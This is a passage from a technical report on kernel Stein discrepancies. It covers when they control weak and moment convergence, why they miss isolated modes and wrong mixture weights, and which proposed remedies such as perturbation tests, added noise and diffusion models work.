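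A tight sequence cannot lose mass to infinity, so some subsequence converges to a limiting distribution. If the KSD tends to zero, this limit should have a KSD of zero, and separation then implies that the limit is P. *Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies* (Barp, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for bounded continuous kernels, separating P from all other distributions is equivalent to controlling convergence for tight sequences. On a closed and bounded region every sequence is tight, so separation is enough. On an unbounded space, a trustworthy kernel must also make the KSD rise when mass escapes to infinity.

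### Why slow decay works

The IMQ kernel does this if it decays slowly enough. Gorham and Mackey proved that its KSD controls weak convergence for any c > 0 and any β between −1 and 0. The target must have a Lipschitz score and be distantly dissipative. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, define the latter condition through the ratio

−(s_p(x) − s_p(y))·(x − y) / ‖x − y‖²,

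whose smallest value over all pairs at distance r must stay above some positive number as r grows. In other words, the scores at two distant points must pull them towards each other, with a strength at least proportional to their distance.

For N(0, I) the ratio is exactly 1. For an equal mixture of two normals centred at −1.5 and 1.5, the score is −x + 1.5 tanh(1.5x). The ratio is negative when both points are close to zero, because the score pushes them apart. But the ratio is at least 1 − 3/|x − y|, which is positive when the points are more than 3 apart, so the mixture qualifies. Fearnhead and colleagues prove that a target qualifies if it is strongly log-concave (curved at least as sharply as some Gaussian) outside a bounded region and its score is bounded inside that region. According to Gorham and Mackey, the posteriors of Bayesian linear, logistic and Huber regression with Gaussian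 priors all qualify.

The KSD is a maximum over test functions, so a single function that grows in the tails is enough to enforce tightness. Consider the vector field

g(x) = −x / (a² + ‖x‖²)^(1−α), with α > 0,

which points towards the origin everywhere. For the standard normal target, the Langevin operator turns it into

(T_P g)(x) = ‖x‖²/(a² + ‖x‖²)^(1−α) + terms that stay bounded.

The leading term grows like ‖x‖^(2α), so the sample's average of T_P g increases without limit if the sample drifts away. But g must also belong to the space generated by the base kernel, which limits how slowly a field may decay. For the IMQ kernel, Gorham and Mackey show that g belongs to the space if a > c/2 and α < (β + 1)/2, so a positive α satisfies the second condition only if β > −1. With β = −1/2, α can be anything below 1/4, so the space contains test functions that grow almost as fast as the square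 root of the distance.

Markov's inequality turns this growth into a bound on the escaping mass. Rescale g to norm one, let h = T_P g, and let −m be a lower bound on h. The average of h over the sample is at most the KSD, so

fraction of the sample beyond radius r ≤ (KSD + m) / (smallest value of h + m beyond r).

The denominator grows with r. Any sequence whose KSD merely stays bounded is therefore tight, and the result for tight sequences does the rest.

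A scaling argument shows why β = −1 is the threshold. In a sample spread evenly over a ball of radius R, two points are typically about R apart, and the product of their scores has order R². Pairs on the same side of the ball have positive products and are closer together, so the kernel gives them more weight than pairs on opposite sides, whose products are negative. For slowly decaying kernels, the net contribution to the squared KSD has order R² × R^(2β) = R^(2+2β), which grows with R only if β > −1.

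The guarantee is numerically weak. Gorham and Mackey bound the Dudley metric, an integral probability metric over test functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope sum to at most one. Their bound shrinks like 1/log(1/KSD), so reducing the KSD from 0.1 to 0.01 only halves it. The constant in front depends on the target and is rarely known. The theorem therefore justifies trusting a KSD that keeps falling, but it does not give a useful error bar for a single value such as 0.03.

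### Other tails, and the sign of the exponent

The Lipschitz condition excludes targets with very light tails, such as the two-valley density proportional to exp(−(x² − 1)²), whose score contains a cubic term. Barp and colleagues replaced the conditions on the target with a more flexible one. For some u > 1/2 and positive constants δ, A and B, every x must satisfy

−s_p(x)·x − δ‖s_p(x)‖₁ ≥ A‖x‖^(2u) − B,

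where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute coordinates. The score must also be continuous, have a finite average length under P, and grow no faster than an exponential of the square root of the distance. The IMQ kernel then controls convergence if −β lies strictly between 0 and 2u − 1.

For a density whose tails fall like exp(−‖x‖^b), 2u equals b, so β must lie strictly between −(b − 1) and 0. Gaussian tails have b = 2, so the range is again −1 to 0. The two-valley density has b = 4, so any β between −3 and 0 works. For tails like exp(−‖x‖^1.5), the range is −1/2 < β < 0, which excludes the popular choice β = −1/2. For Laplace tails, b = 1 and no β works.

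Gorham and Mackey write the kernel as (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^β with β negative, whereas Barp and colleagues write it as (c² + ‖x − y‖²)^(−γ) with γ positive, so β = −1/2 and γ = 1/2 describe the same kernel. Putting +1/2 into the first form gives a function that increases with distance and is not a kernel. For example, with c = 1, the points 0 and 3, and the weights 1 and −1, the double sum is 1 + 1 − 2 × 3.16 = −4.32, but the double sum for a kernel is never negative.

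### Targets with bounded scores

A distant point raises the KSD because its score is large. If the target's tails fall no faster than exponentially, the score usually stays bounded and this effect disappears. Gorham and Mackey proved that when the score is bounded, the KSD does not control convergence in any dimension if the base kernel and its derivatives vanish at infinity. The IMQ kernel meets this condition for every negative β. Their counterexample places n points along a line at distances n, 2n, …, n² from the origin.

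The problem can be severe for a Cauchy target, whose score, −2x/(1 + x²), never exceeds 1 in absolute value. With the IMQ kernel (c = 1, β = −1/2), k_p(x, x) = s_p(x)² + 1, which averages 1.5 under the target, so the squared KSD of 100 perfect draws has mean 0.015. The points 100, 200, …, 10,000 have scores close to zero, and k_p is close to zero between different points, so their squared KSD is about 0.010. This absurd sample has a smaller KSD than perfect draws usually do, so comparing it with perfect draws of the same size does not expose it, although that comparison did work for the Gaussian target.

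Barp and colleagues extend the result to targets whose score decays to zero, such as any Student's t distribution. For these, the KSD fails with every bounded base kernel, whether or not the kernel vanishes at infinity. All the test functions then fade to zero far from the origin, so their averages over a sample that lies far out are near zero, as they are for a perfect sample.

Bounded scores also occur in common models. In logistic regression, each observation contributes a gradient no longer than its covariate vector, so the gradient of the log likelihood is bounded. A flat prior adds nothing to this gradient, so the posterior score is bounded too. Gorham and Mackey use such a posterior in one of their sampler comparisons, which therefore lies outside their guarantee. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² adds −x/σ² to the score and restores the guarantee.

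### Diffusion operators

For heavy-tailed targets, one remedy is to change the Stein operator. A diffusion Stein operator inserts a matrix m(x) that can grow with distance:

(T g)(x) = ∇·(p(x) m(x) g(x)) / p(x).

Applying the Langevin operator to m g instead of g, where m(x) is a matrix, keeps the KSD's closed form and changes the base kernel from k(x, y) to m(x) k(x, y) m(y)ᵀ. For example, a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions has score s_p(x) = −(ν + d)x/(ν + ‖x‖²). If m(x) is the identity matrix times 1 + ‖x‖²/ν, the product m(x)s_p(x) is −(ν + d)x/ν, so the pull towards the centre is proportional to distance, as for a Gaussian.

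Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies*, tested this choice with ν = 6 in five dimensions. They took n draws from the target and added one point at (n + 1, …, n + 1) with weight 1/(n + 1), which shifts the mean by 1 in every coordinate for every n. The ordinary KSD with an IMQ kernel fell to zero as n grew. The diffusion version, which also used a modified kernel, stayed away from zero on this sample and fell to zero on draws from the target.

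The user needs some knowledge of the tails to choose an m that matches them. For the t distribution, the theorem behind the method guarantees convergence of means only when ν > 5, so it does not cover the Cauchy distribution.

### Bounded Stein kernels

The ordinary KSD can also stay large when a sequence converges weakly. Take n perfect draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and add a single point at distance n. The added point barely changes the average of any bounded function, so the sequence still converges weakly. But k_p at that point is about n², which contributes about 1 to the squared KSD however large n becomes. The point also shifts the mean by about 1, so whether the large KSD is a defect depends on what the sample is for.

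Barp and colleagues constructed the first KSDs that tend to zero exactly when the sequence converges weakly. For coordinate i of the vector field, they use the base kernel

a(x) (xᵢyᵢ + k(x, y)) a(y), with a(x) = (c² + ‖x‖²)^(−γ),

where the exponent γ depends on the tails of the target. They call a(x) a tilting function. For the standard normal, γ = 1 meets their conditions and makes the Stein kernel bounded, so no single point can dominate the sum.

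The product xᵢyᵢ enforces tightness. It adds the field g(x) = −x/(c² + ‖x‖²). For the standard normal, T_P g tends to 1 far from the origin, while its average under P is zero. If a sample escapes to infinity, the average of T_P g over the sample is therefore near 1 instead of 0, so the KSD cannot vanish. Because this term controls the tails, k itself can decay quickly and can even be Gaussian.

### Means, variances and the Wasserstein distance

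Weak convergence concerns only bounded functions, so it does not guarantee that the mean or the variance converges, and most users of a sampler want those quantities. Fearnhead and colleagues point out that the most common KSDs control the Dudley metric but not the Wasserstein distance. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that the KSD cannot control second moments if the score grows at most linearly and the base kernel and its mixed derivatives are bounded. This result covers the IMQ, Gaussian and Matérn kernels.

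One example uses a standard normal target in five dimensions. The sample consists of n draws from the target and one added point x, which has weight 1/(n + 1) and coordinates all equal to √(n + 1). In the limit, x doubles the variance of each coordinate, from 1 to 2, and gives every pair of coordinates a covariance of 1. But it adds only about 5/n to the squared KSD, because ‖x‖² + 5 is about 5n and the squared weight is about 1/n². Draws from the target alone have a squared KSD of about 10/n. In the experiment, the ordinary IMQ KSD fell to zero.

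The cure is again to admit test functions that grow faster. Kanagawa and colleagues propose a kernel they call IMQ⁺, which for second moments and the Langevin operator is

k(x, y) = √(1 + ‖x‖²) √(1 + ‖y‖²) / √(1 + ‖x − y‖²) + 1 + x·y.

The term x·y adds the field g(x) = −x to the test functions. For the standard normal, this gives T_P g = ‖x‖² − d, whose average is zero only if the total second moment is correct. The KSD with this kernel stayed away from zero in the experiment. Under conditions that require roughly Gaussian tails, the paper proves that this KSD tends to zero if and only if the sequence converges weakly and its second moments converge, which is equivalent to convergence in the 2-Wasserstein distance. Similar kernels do the same for any higher moment.

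The drawback of this more sensitive kernel is that k_p(x, x) grows like ‖x‖⁴ instead of ‖x‖², so the value for a finite sample depends more heavily on its few most extreme points.

Kanagawa and colleagues also prove explicit rates for a Matérn kernel with the same kind of growing factors. In five dimensions, with Matérn smoothness 3/2, a close relative of the Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times KSD^0.10, so halving the bound requires a KSD about 900 times smaller. This rate is still better than the logarithmic one for the IMQ kernel, because the Matérn kernel is less smooth and its space contains functions with finer detail. Kanagawa and colleagues suspect that the rate can be improved, although some dependence on dimension is natural because the Wasserstein distance itself shrinks slowly in high dimensions.

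### Choosing a kernel, a scale and a preconditioner

The choice of kernel depends first on how the target's score behaves far from the centre. If the score grows roughly in proportion to distance, the IMQ kernel with β = −1/2 is a sensible default. Gorham and Mackey's theorem covers every β between −1 and 0, but they chose −1/2 as a default and supported it with experiments. If the conclusions depend on means or variances, IMQ⁺ has the stronger guarantee, and Kanagawa and colleagues recommend it as a default "but not as a universal solution". If the score is bounded, neither kernel is safe with the Langevin operator, and the user needs a diffusion operator or a base kernel that grows. These conditions can be hard to check for a complicated model, which Kanagawa and colleagues acknowledge as a practical limit of their results.

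The length-scale ℓ matters even though the convergence theorems hold for any fixed value. For the kernel (1 + ‖x − y‖²/ℓ²)^(−1/2), the diagonal of the Stein kernel is

k_p(x, x) = ‖s_p(x)‖² + d/ℓ².

If ℓ is very small, the second term dominates, and any n distinct points have a squared KSD of about d/(nℓ²) wherever they lie. If ℓ is very large, the kernel is almost constant. As Fearnhead and colleagues note, a constant kernel reduces the KSD to the length of the average score. For a standard normal target, this equals the length of the sample mean, so every sample whose mean is at the origin would have a KSD near zero.

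A common compromise is to set ℓ to the median distance between points. Kanagawa and colleagues computed it from target draws in one of their experiments, and Gorham and Mackey computed it from the initial sample in one of theirs. This is a heuristic, and the theorems above assume a kernel that does not change with the sample. When comparing several samplers, the user should use the same ℓ for all of them, because KSDs with different length-scales are different measures.

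A single length-scale works poorly if the coordinates have very different spreads, for example if one parameter varies by thousandths and another by hundreds. Preconditioning replaces ‖x − y‖² in the kernel by (x − y)ᵀM(x − y), where M is a positive definite matrix, typically an estimate of the target's inverse covariance. This is the same as multiplying the kernel's inputs by a fixed invertible matrix. Barp and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible, Lipschitz changes of the inputs, which include this one, preserve the property their separation results depend on.

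Convergence control also survives, as a change of variables shows. Let A be the symmetric square root of M, and let P′ be the distribution of AX when X is drawn from P. Then

(T_P g)(x) = (T_P′ (A f))(Ax), where g(x) = f(Ax).

The preconditioned KSD on the original space is therefore within constant factors of the ordinary IMQ KSD on the transformed space. The transformation also preserves distant dissipativity and the Lipschitz condition, so the theorem of Gorham and Mackey applies. This argument requires M to be fixed in advance. It does not show that preconditioning makes the KSD more sensitive at a given sample size, which is a practical expectation that a user can check by computing the KSD of samples with known faults.

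These guarantees concern the limit as the KSD tends to zero. If the target has isolated modes, the KSD may not detect that a sample gives them the wrong weights until the sample is very large, even with a kernel that controls convergence.

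## Why missing modes and wrong mode weights go unnoticed

Two modes are isolated when almost no probability lies between them. A sampler that starts in one may never reach the other, even if it samples the first perfectly. The KSD of its output may then be as small as that of a perfect sample from the whole target. The KSD can also be this small when the output covers both modes in the wrong proportions. *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) demonstrates this failure for three methods that use the target only through its score: score matching, the KSD and a sampling algorithm built on the same operator as the KSD.

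### What the score records about mode weights

The score is a slope, so it determines the relative height of two peaks only through an integral along a path between them:

log p(b) − log p(a) = ∫ₐᵇ s_p(x) dx.

When a and b are the peaks of isolated modes, part of the path crosses the gap, where a sample has no points.

Take a target that puts weight w on N(m, 1) and weight 1 − w on N(−m, 1). Its score is

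s_p(x) = −x + m tanh(mx + ½ log(w/(1 − w))).

The hyperbolic tangent is close to −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so in each mode the score is nearly that of the component alone, −x − m or −x + m. The weight w affects only the point where the tangent changes sign, x = −log(w/(1 − w))/(2m). With m = 5, raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 moves this point from 0 to −0.22. At x = 2, three standard deviations from the right-hand peak, the scores for the two weights differ by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A draw from N(5, 1) falls below zero about three times in ten million, so w has almost no effect on the scores at the points of an ordinary-sized sample.

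The same holds for mixtures whose components are not Gaussian. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that the score of any mixture at x is an average of the component scores, weighted by the probability that each component produced x. If one component almost certainly produced x, the mixture's score is nearly that component's score, and the mixture weights barely affect it. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) makes the same observation about score matching. If the density between the modes is positive, the score there does determine their relative weight, but a sample with few or no points in that region gives too little evidence to estimate it.

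### A bound for two Gaussians

Now let the target be the equal mixture, with score −x + m tanh(mx), and let every sample point come from N(m, 1), which has score −x + m. The difference is

s_p(x) − s_q(x) = m tanh(mx) − m = −2m/(1 + exp(2mx)).

This is about −2m to the left of zero and almost nothing to the right, where nearly all the sample lies. In the score-difference form of the squared KSD, a kernel that never exceeds 1 in absolute value can be replaced by 1, so the KSD is at most the average of |s_p − s_q| under Q. The density of N(m, 1) is φ(x) exp(mx − m²/2), where φ is the standard normal density, and the average simplifies to

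m exp(−m²/2) ∫ φ(x)/cosh(mx) dx.

Since φ never exceeds 1/√(2π) and the integral of 1/cosh(mx) is π/m,

KSD ≤ √(π/2) exp(−m²/2).

When a sample misses half of the target, the signal therefore shrinks exponentially with the square of the separation. To be detectable, it has to exceed the noise. With the IMQ kernel used earlier (c = 1, β = −1/2), the squared KSD of n perfect draws is about 2/n on average. Signal and noise are equal when n is about (4/π) exp(m²).

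| m | Share of the sample beyond the midpoint | Upper bound on the KSD | Points needed for noise to match the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.41 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.17 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.014 | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.0004 | 10⁷ |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.000005 | 10¹¹ |

The true KSD is a little below the bound (about 0.012 at m = 3 with the IMQ kernel), so the required sample sizes are slightly larger. Storing 10¹¹ points would be hard, and computing the KSD also requires summing over all pairs of them.

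The first row shows why the KSD detected that Gorham and Mackey's sample came from only one component. With centres at ±1.5, the exact KSD of the single component is about 0.27, while 1,000 perfect draws from the mixture give about 0.04. If the centres had been at ±5, the same experiment with 1,000 points would not have detected the missing component.

Wrong mode weights are even harder to detect than a missing mode. The sample average of T_P g is linear in the sample's distribution. A sample with 80 percent of its points in the right-hand mode and 20 percent in the left is a mixture of 60 percent N(m, 1) and 40 percent the correct target, and the target part contributes zero for every g. The sample's KSD is therefore exactly 0.6 times the KSD of a sample from N(m, 1) alone, whatever the kernel.

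A sample can miss most of the target's mass and still have a small KSD. If the mode the sampler found holds a fraction w of the target's mass, the same derivation gives the earlier bound multiplied by √((1 − w)/w). At m = 5, a sample that misses 99.9 percent of that mass has a KSD of at most 0.00015.

### Experiments with isolated modes

Wenliang and Kanagawa computed half the Fisher divergence for mixtures of two unit-variance Gaussians, with centres that their reported values imply are near ±6. When the sample distribution was one component and the target was the equal mixture, the result was only 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. It rose to only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ when the missing component held 99.9 percent of the target's mass. When both mixtures contained both components, but one component had a weight of 0.5 in one mixture and 0.1 in the other, the result was 3.8 × 10⁻⁸.

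They then tested whether a different kernel would help by computing the KSD's test field (ξ_Q in the notation above, before rescaling to norm one). For Gaussian and IMQ kernels with five length-scales from 0.5 to 10, the field peaked at around 10⁻⁸ in the equal mixture and stayed below 10⁻⁶ in every case. The IMQ kernel's slow decay solves the problem of mass escaping to infinity, but it does not help here.

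Algorithms that use the same field to move points also stall when the KSD is low. Stein variational gradient descent moves a set of points step by step towards the target, and Wenliang and Kanagawa show that the step at any point x is no longer than √k(x, x) times the KSD of the current set. Points that fill only one mode, or both modes in the wrong proportions, therefore hardly move. In Wenliang and Kanagawa's experiments, starting from widely dispersed points did not by itself fix this.

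KSD hypothesis tests also fail to detect a missing mode when the modes are far apart. Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, drew 1,000 points from one component of an equal two-Gaussian mixture and tested them against the mixture at the 5 percent level, 100 times for each separation. Once the peaks were 6 or more apart (m ≥ 3 in the notation above), the KSD test rejected about as rarely as it would for a sample from the full mixture. This is consistent with the table, where about 10,000 points are needed at m = 3. Two refinements of the test, one that combines many kernels and one that evaluates the test field at a few chosen locations, did no better.

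### Missing modes and extra modes

The KSD is far more sensitive to a mode that the sample has and the target lacks than to a missing mode. Let the target be N(m, 1) and let half of the sample come from N(−m, 1). Near −m, the target's score is about 2m and the sample's own score averages zero, so the scores differ by about 2m for half of the sample. The KSD is then about m times the square root of the average kernel value within a mode, or 0.84m with the IMQ kernel. At m = 5 this is 4.2, almost a million times the value for the missing mode at the same distance. With only 1 percent of the sample in the false mode, the KSD would still be 0.084, nearly twice the value for 1,000 exact draws from the target.

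Missing modes go unnoticed because the KSD averages over the sample. A score difference counts only where the sample has points, and the sample has none in a missing mode.

The errors that the KSD misses depend on which distribution is the target. When a user checks a sampler, the KSD penalises samples where the target has no mass but largely ignores modes that the sampler never found. When a user checks a trained model against data, the model is the target, so the KSD penalises a model that fails to cover some of the data but largely ignores an isolated mode that the model has far from all the data. Wenliang and Kanagawa give the same warning about score matching, where a fitted model can have a component far from every observation.

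### Why the convergence guarantees still hold

These results are consistent with the theorems on separation and convergence control. The equal mixture meets Gorham and Mackey's conditions for every m, by the same calculation as for m = 1.5, so the IMQ KSD controls convergence to it. As samples from N(5, 1) grow, their KSD levels off just below 0.000005. Both theorems require only that this limit be above zero.

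As the modes move apart, any bound on the Wasserstein distance in terms of the KSD needs a larger constant. The distance between N(m, 1) and the equal mixture is exactly m, since half of the mass has to move a distance of 2m, so it grows with the separation while the KSD falls towards zero. Wenliang and Kanagawa trace the constant to the speed of the Langevin diffusion. A particle that starts in one of two distant modes takes a time exponential in the separation to cross to the other, so the initial rate of change, which the KSD measures, is almost zero.

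Liu, Duncan and Gandy study the opposite limit, in which the target changes as the sample grows. They prove that if the distance Δ between the two peaks increases and n grows more slowly than exp(Δ²/64), the power of the KSD test falls to its false-alarm rate. The theorem holds in any dimension and for any mixing weight. Its rate is conservative, because in the one-dimensional example the test stays powerless until n is of order exp(Δ²/4).

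### Local operators average to zero on each mode

A natural response is to look for a better Stein operator. To see what such an operator would need, split the real line at the midpoint of the equal mixture and integrate the Langevin operator over the right half only. Since p T_P g is the derivative of pg,

∫₀^∞ (T_P g)(x) p(x) dx = −p(0) g(0).

So the average over the right half nearly vanishes on its own, for every g, and the remainder is proportional to the density at the midpoint. Suppose that the sample distribution is the target with its left half deleted. Its average of T_P g is −2p(0)g(0), and the largest value of |g(0)| among fields of norm one is √k(0, 0). With k(0, 0) = 1, the KSD is exactly

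2p(0) = √(2/π) exp(−m²/2),

which is 0.009 at m = 3. The density in the gap is the only thing that connects the two halves. In higher dimensions the corresponding quantity is the flow of pg across a surface that separates the modes.

The argument extends to other operators. Suppose that the target has two pieces, A and B, with no probability between them, and that the value of Tg at a point depends only on the derivatives of log p and the values and derivatives of g at that point. Any test function g can be altered to give a function h that equals g on A and falls smoothly to zero inside the gap. Since h is still a valid test function, Th averages to zero under the target. Th equals Tg on A and is zero on B, so Tg must average to zero over A alone. The same holds for B. Every reweighting of the two pieces therefore satisfies the identity and has zero discrepancy. Changing the kernel, using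 higher derivatives or inserting a bounded matrix that depends on position does not change this result.

*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) states that when the supports are disjoint, any divergence that relies on scores alone, including the Stein discrepancy, can be zero even when the two distributions differ. Using differences instead of derivatives does not solve the problem. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) plots a discrete version of the Fisher divergence for mixtures of two Poisson distributions. The divergence identifies the true mixing proportion when the components overlap, but is almost constant in the proportion when they are far apart.

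Fully fixing the problem therefore requires information that compares one mode with another. The energy function E contains this information, but the KSD loses it by using only the gradient of E. For two peaks a and b, E(a) − E(b) is the log of the density at b divided by the density at a, and computing it takes two evaluations and no path between the peaks. If the modes are roughly Gaussian, the mass of each is proportional to its peak height times the square root of the determinant of its covariance. A user can therefore estimate the relative masses from the energy once the modes have been located, but locating them is difficult.

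### Reweighting the operator

Afzali, Muthukumarana and Wang (2025), in *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference via a Weighted Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, propose a mode-sensitive KSD. They multiply the finished Langevin operator by a weight,

ω(x) (T_P g)(x), with ω(x) = γ/(|log p(x)| + ε),

where γ and ε are positive constants. The closed formula for the KSD survives, with each entry of the Stein kernel multiplied by ω(x)ω(y).

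The proposal has a basic flaw. The paper states that the weighted operator still has mean zero under the target, but integration by parts gives

E_P[ω T_P g] = −E_P[g·∇ω],

which is zero for all g only if the weight is constant. For the standard normal target with g(x) = x, γ = 1 and negligible ε, the average is about 0.30. Perfect draws therefore have a discrepancy that does not tend to zero, and a lower value need not mean a better sample. Moving the weight inside the operator, so that it multiplies g before the derivatives act, restores the identity. The result is then an ordinary KSD with the base kernel ω(x)k(x, y)ω(y), and it is subject to the argument above if the weight is bounded, as the paper assumes.

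The weight also depends on the normalising constant. That constant adds a term to log p, which does not cancel inside the absolute value, although Afzali and colleagues argue that it does. With the unnormalised density exp(−x²/2), log p is zero at the centre, so the weight there is γ/ε, which is very large when ε is small. With the normalised density, it is about γ/0.92. Afzali and colleagues also describe the weight as larger in low-density regions, but it shrinks as the density falls towards zero, because |log p| grows.

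The reported experiments are nevertheless favourable. Afzali and colleagues fitted flexible densities by generalised Bayesian inference, replacing the log likelihood with a loss proportional to the squared discrepancy. In a set of 82 galaxy velocities, they replaced 10 or 20 percent of the observations with a tight cluster far from the rest. The ordinary KSD led to a fit with one peak, and the weighted version led to a fit with both. The outcome was the same for the most clearly bimodal gene-expression measurement in a set of 444 lung tumours. But in both cases the data had a mode that the fitted model lacked, and the KSD is usually sensitive to that kind of mismatch, so the experiments do not test the blindness directly. They show that the weighted loss leads to different fits, but because the identity fails, there is no general reason to expect those fits to have the right proportions.

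### Jumping between the modes

Liu, Duncan and Gandy change the sample and keep the Stein operator the same. Before computing the KSD, they move each point by a random rule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. If the sample came from the target, the moved sample also follows it, so the test keeps its false-alarm rate. If not, the move may turn an error that barely raises the KSD into one that raises it clearly.

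Their rule works as follows:

1. Run an optimiser on the log density from many starting points to locate the peaks μ₁, μ₂, … and estimate the covariance around each.
2. For each sample point x, pick two different peaks at random, say μᵢ and μⱼ, and propose the point that lies in the same position relative to θμⱼ as x does relative to θμᵢ, after adjusting for the shapes of the modes. The number θ sets the length of the jump.
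3. Accept the proposal with a probability that depends on the ratio of the target's densities at the new and old points, and otherwise leave x where it is.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then compute the KSD of the moved points.

Step 3 brings in the non-local information, since the density ratio compares places on opposite sides of the gap.

The jump length should be slightly off, with θ close but not equal to 1. If θ = 1 and the modes have the same shape, points from the mode that the sampler found land in exactly the right positions in the mode that it missed, so the moves correct the sample and the KSD remains small. With θ slightly different from 1, the points land off-centre. Moves in both directions still balance in a sample from the target, so each mode keeps its shape. If the sample has the wrong weights, the moves do not balance and they distort each mode, and the KSD responds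 to distortion within a mode. The rule must also not be able to reach every point from every other, because a chain that could do so would eventually turn any sample into a correct one, leaving no error to detect.

Liu, Duncan and Gandy use values of θ between 0.5 and 1.5. One version of their test adds the KSD of the original sample to the KSDs for all these values, so the total is zero only if Q = P. Another version picks the best θ on held-out data. They tested 1,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians 6 apart with the wrong mixing weights. Both versions rejected almost every time when the weights were far off, while the ordinary test rejected about 5 percent of the time whatever the weights were. Both also gained power on a 50-dimensional mixture of 20 components, half of them curved, where the ordinary test failed throughout.

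A more realistic example is the posterior distribution of four sensors' positions, inferred from noisy distances. The researchers ran a sampler designed for multimodal targets ten times at each of three step scales and kept 4,000 points per run. The output appeared to cover all the modes at scale 0.5 and visibly missed some at 0.1 and 1.08. At 1.08, every test rejected at least seven of the ten runs. At 0.1, the version with a tuned θ rejected eight, while all the other tests, including the ordinary KSD and the version that sums the KSDs, rejected none. At 0.5, the tuned version rejected none, as it should.

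This is the most convincing repair for someone who has only an energy and a sample. But if the optimiser in step 1 never finds a mode, no point can jump to it, and the test is no more sensitive to that mode than before. According to the paper, locating the modes in high dimensions can be extremely difficult and take a lot of computation, and the jumps suit modes with roughly elliptical contours.

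### Adding noise

Multiplying every point by a factor a < 1 and adding Gaussian noise with variance 1 − a² closes the gap between modes without any search. Unit-variance components keep their variance and weights, while their centres move from ±m to ±am. With m = 5 and a = 0.3, the centres move to ±1.5, and the bound on the KSD of the one-component sample rises from 0.000005 to 0.41. Twenty or thirty points would then be enough to distinguish that sample from a perfect one.

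Adding noise to the sample is easy, but the comparison also requires the score of the noisy target, which is hard to compute because it involves an integral over the original target. Liu, Duncan and Gandy reject adding noise for this reason.

Wenliang and Kanagawa try to avoid the integral by adding noise to the sample and, instead of adding noise to the target, flattening it to a power p^β with β between 0 and 1, whose score is β s_p. For each noise level they choose the β that minimises the KSD, then take the largest KSD over all noise levels. On two-component mixtures the result varied more clearly with the mixing weight than the ordinary KSD, with smaller estimation errors, but it still could not reliably identify the correct weight of 0.5. It is also not a valid discrepancy, because it can be zero for two Gaussians that differ only in variance and above zero for two identical non-Gaussian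 distributions. They suggest using it only to look for isolated components after an ordinary KSD test.

Flattening the target without adding noise does not work, because it changes the mass of each mode. Wenliang and Kanagawa show that when an algorithm starts from a flat version of the target and gradually restores it, the points divide correctly between the modes while the modes still overlap. Once the modes separate, the correct proportions continue to change but no points can cross, so the sample keeps the proportions it had when they separated.

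### How diffusion models recover the weights

Diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a gradual addition of noise, can reproduce the proportions of well-separated modes even though they learn scores. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, explain this by the many noise levels used in training. As noise is added, a falls from 1 to nearly 0 and the centres ±am move from ±m almost to zero. At some intermediate noise level the modes overlap, and the score depends clearly on the weights.

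The paper measures this with a sensitivity index. Let γ* be the true weight of one component. For every other weight γ, the paper takes the score-matching loss between the mixtures with weights γ* and γ, averaged over all noise levels, and divides it by (γ − γ*)². The index is the smallest of these ratios, so the squared error in the weight is at most the loss divided by the index. For two Gaussians with equal spherical covariances, the paper proves a positive lower bound on the index that holds in any dimension. In the paper's calculations for centres 9 apart, the index was at least 0.27 for every true weight, so the squared error was at most about four times the loss. With the ordinary score-matching loss, which adds no noise, the corresponding ratio is close to zero at that distance.

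If this explanation is right, the weights should be wrong when the noise schedule, which sets how much time the process spends at each level, gives too little time to the informative levels. Dennehy and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten ones and eights, compressed by a neural network and mixed so that 40 percent were ones. With 100 generation steps, the relative error in that proportion was 1 percent under a standard schedule and 31 percent under a schedule that cut the index tenfold, although the individual images looked about as good. In a parallel experiment on Gaussian mixtures, the sampler used the exact score, so the errors came entirely from the coarse steps. The weights became inaccurate, but the means and covariances of the modes stayed accurate.

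*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) studies data that follow one of two regression lines with opposite slopes, in unknown proportions. It proves that at any fixed noise level, the signal about the proportions vanishes as the slopes grow. In this report's notation, am also grows with m if a is fixed. The paper's estimator of the slopes and proportions is asymptotically as precise as maximum likelihood when the loss covers the whole range of noise levels and the signal left at the noisiest level tends to zero as the sample grows.

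OuYang and colleagues instead obtain the missing comparison by training an energy model at several noise levels and adding a classification task, predicting which level a point came from. The answer depends on the ratio of the densities at two levels. Near a peak, the low-noise density is proportional to that mode's own weight, while the high-noise density blends both modes, so the ratio depends on the weight. In their example with two Gaussians, changing the left-hand weight from 0.2 to 0.8 left the scores nearly identical but clearly changed the classification probabilities.

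These results suggest that the KSD could be used with a diffusion model by adding noise to the sample and comparing it with the model's learned score at noise levels where the modes overlap. The model would supply the noisy score that Wenliang and Kanagawa had to approximate. This does not help with a Bayesian posterior, because diffusion models learn the mode proportions from training data, and a user checking a posterior sampler has an energy but no such data.

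### Reference samples

If a trustworthy sample from the target is available, the problem mostly disappears. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1 between N(5, 1) and the equal mixture is about 0.54, and it stays there as the modes move further apart. A user can also cluster the points and compare the fraction of each sample in each cluster. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* recommends a similar workaround for fitting models, which is to cluster the data, fit a model to each cluster, and weight each model by the number of observations in its cluster.

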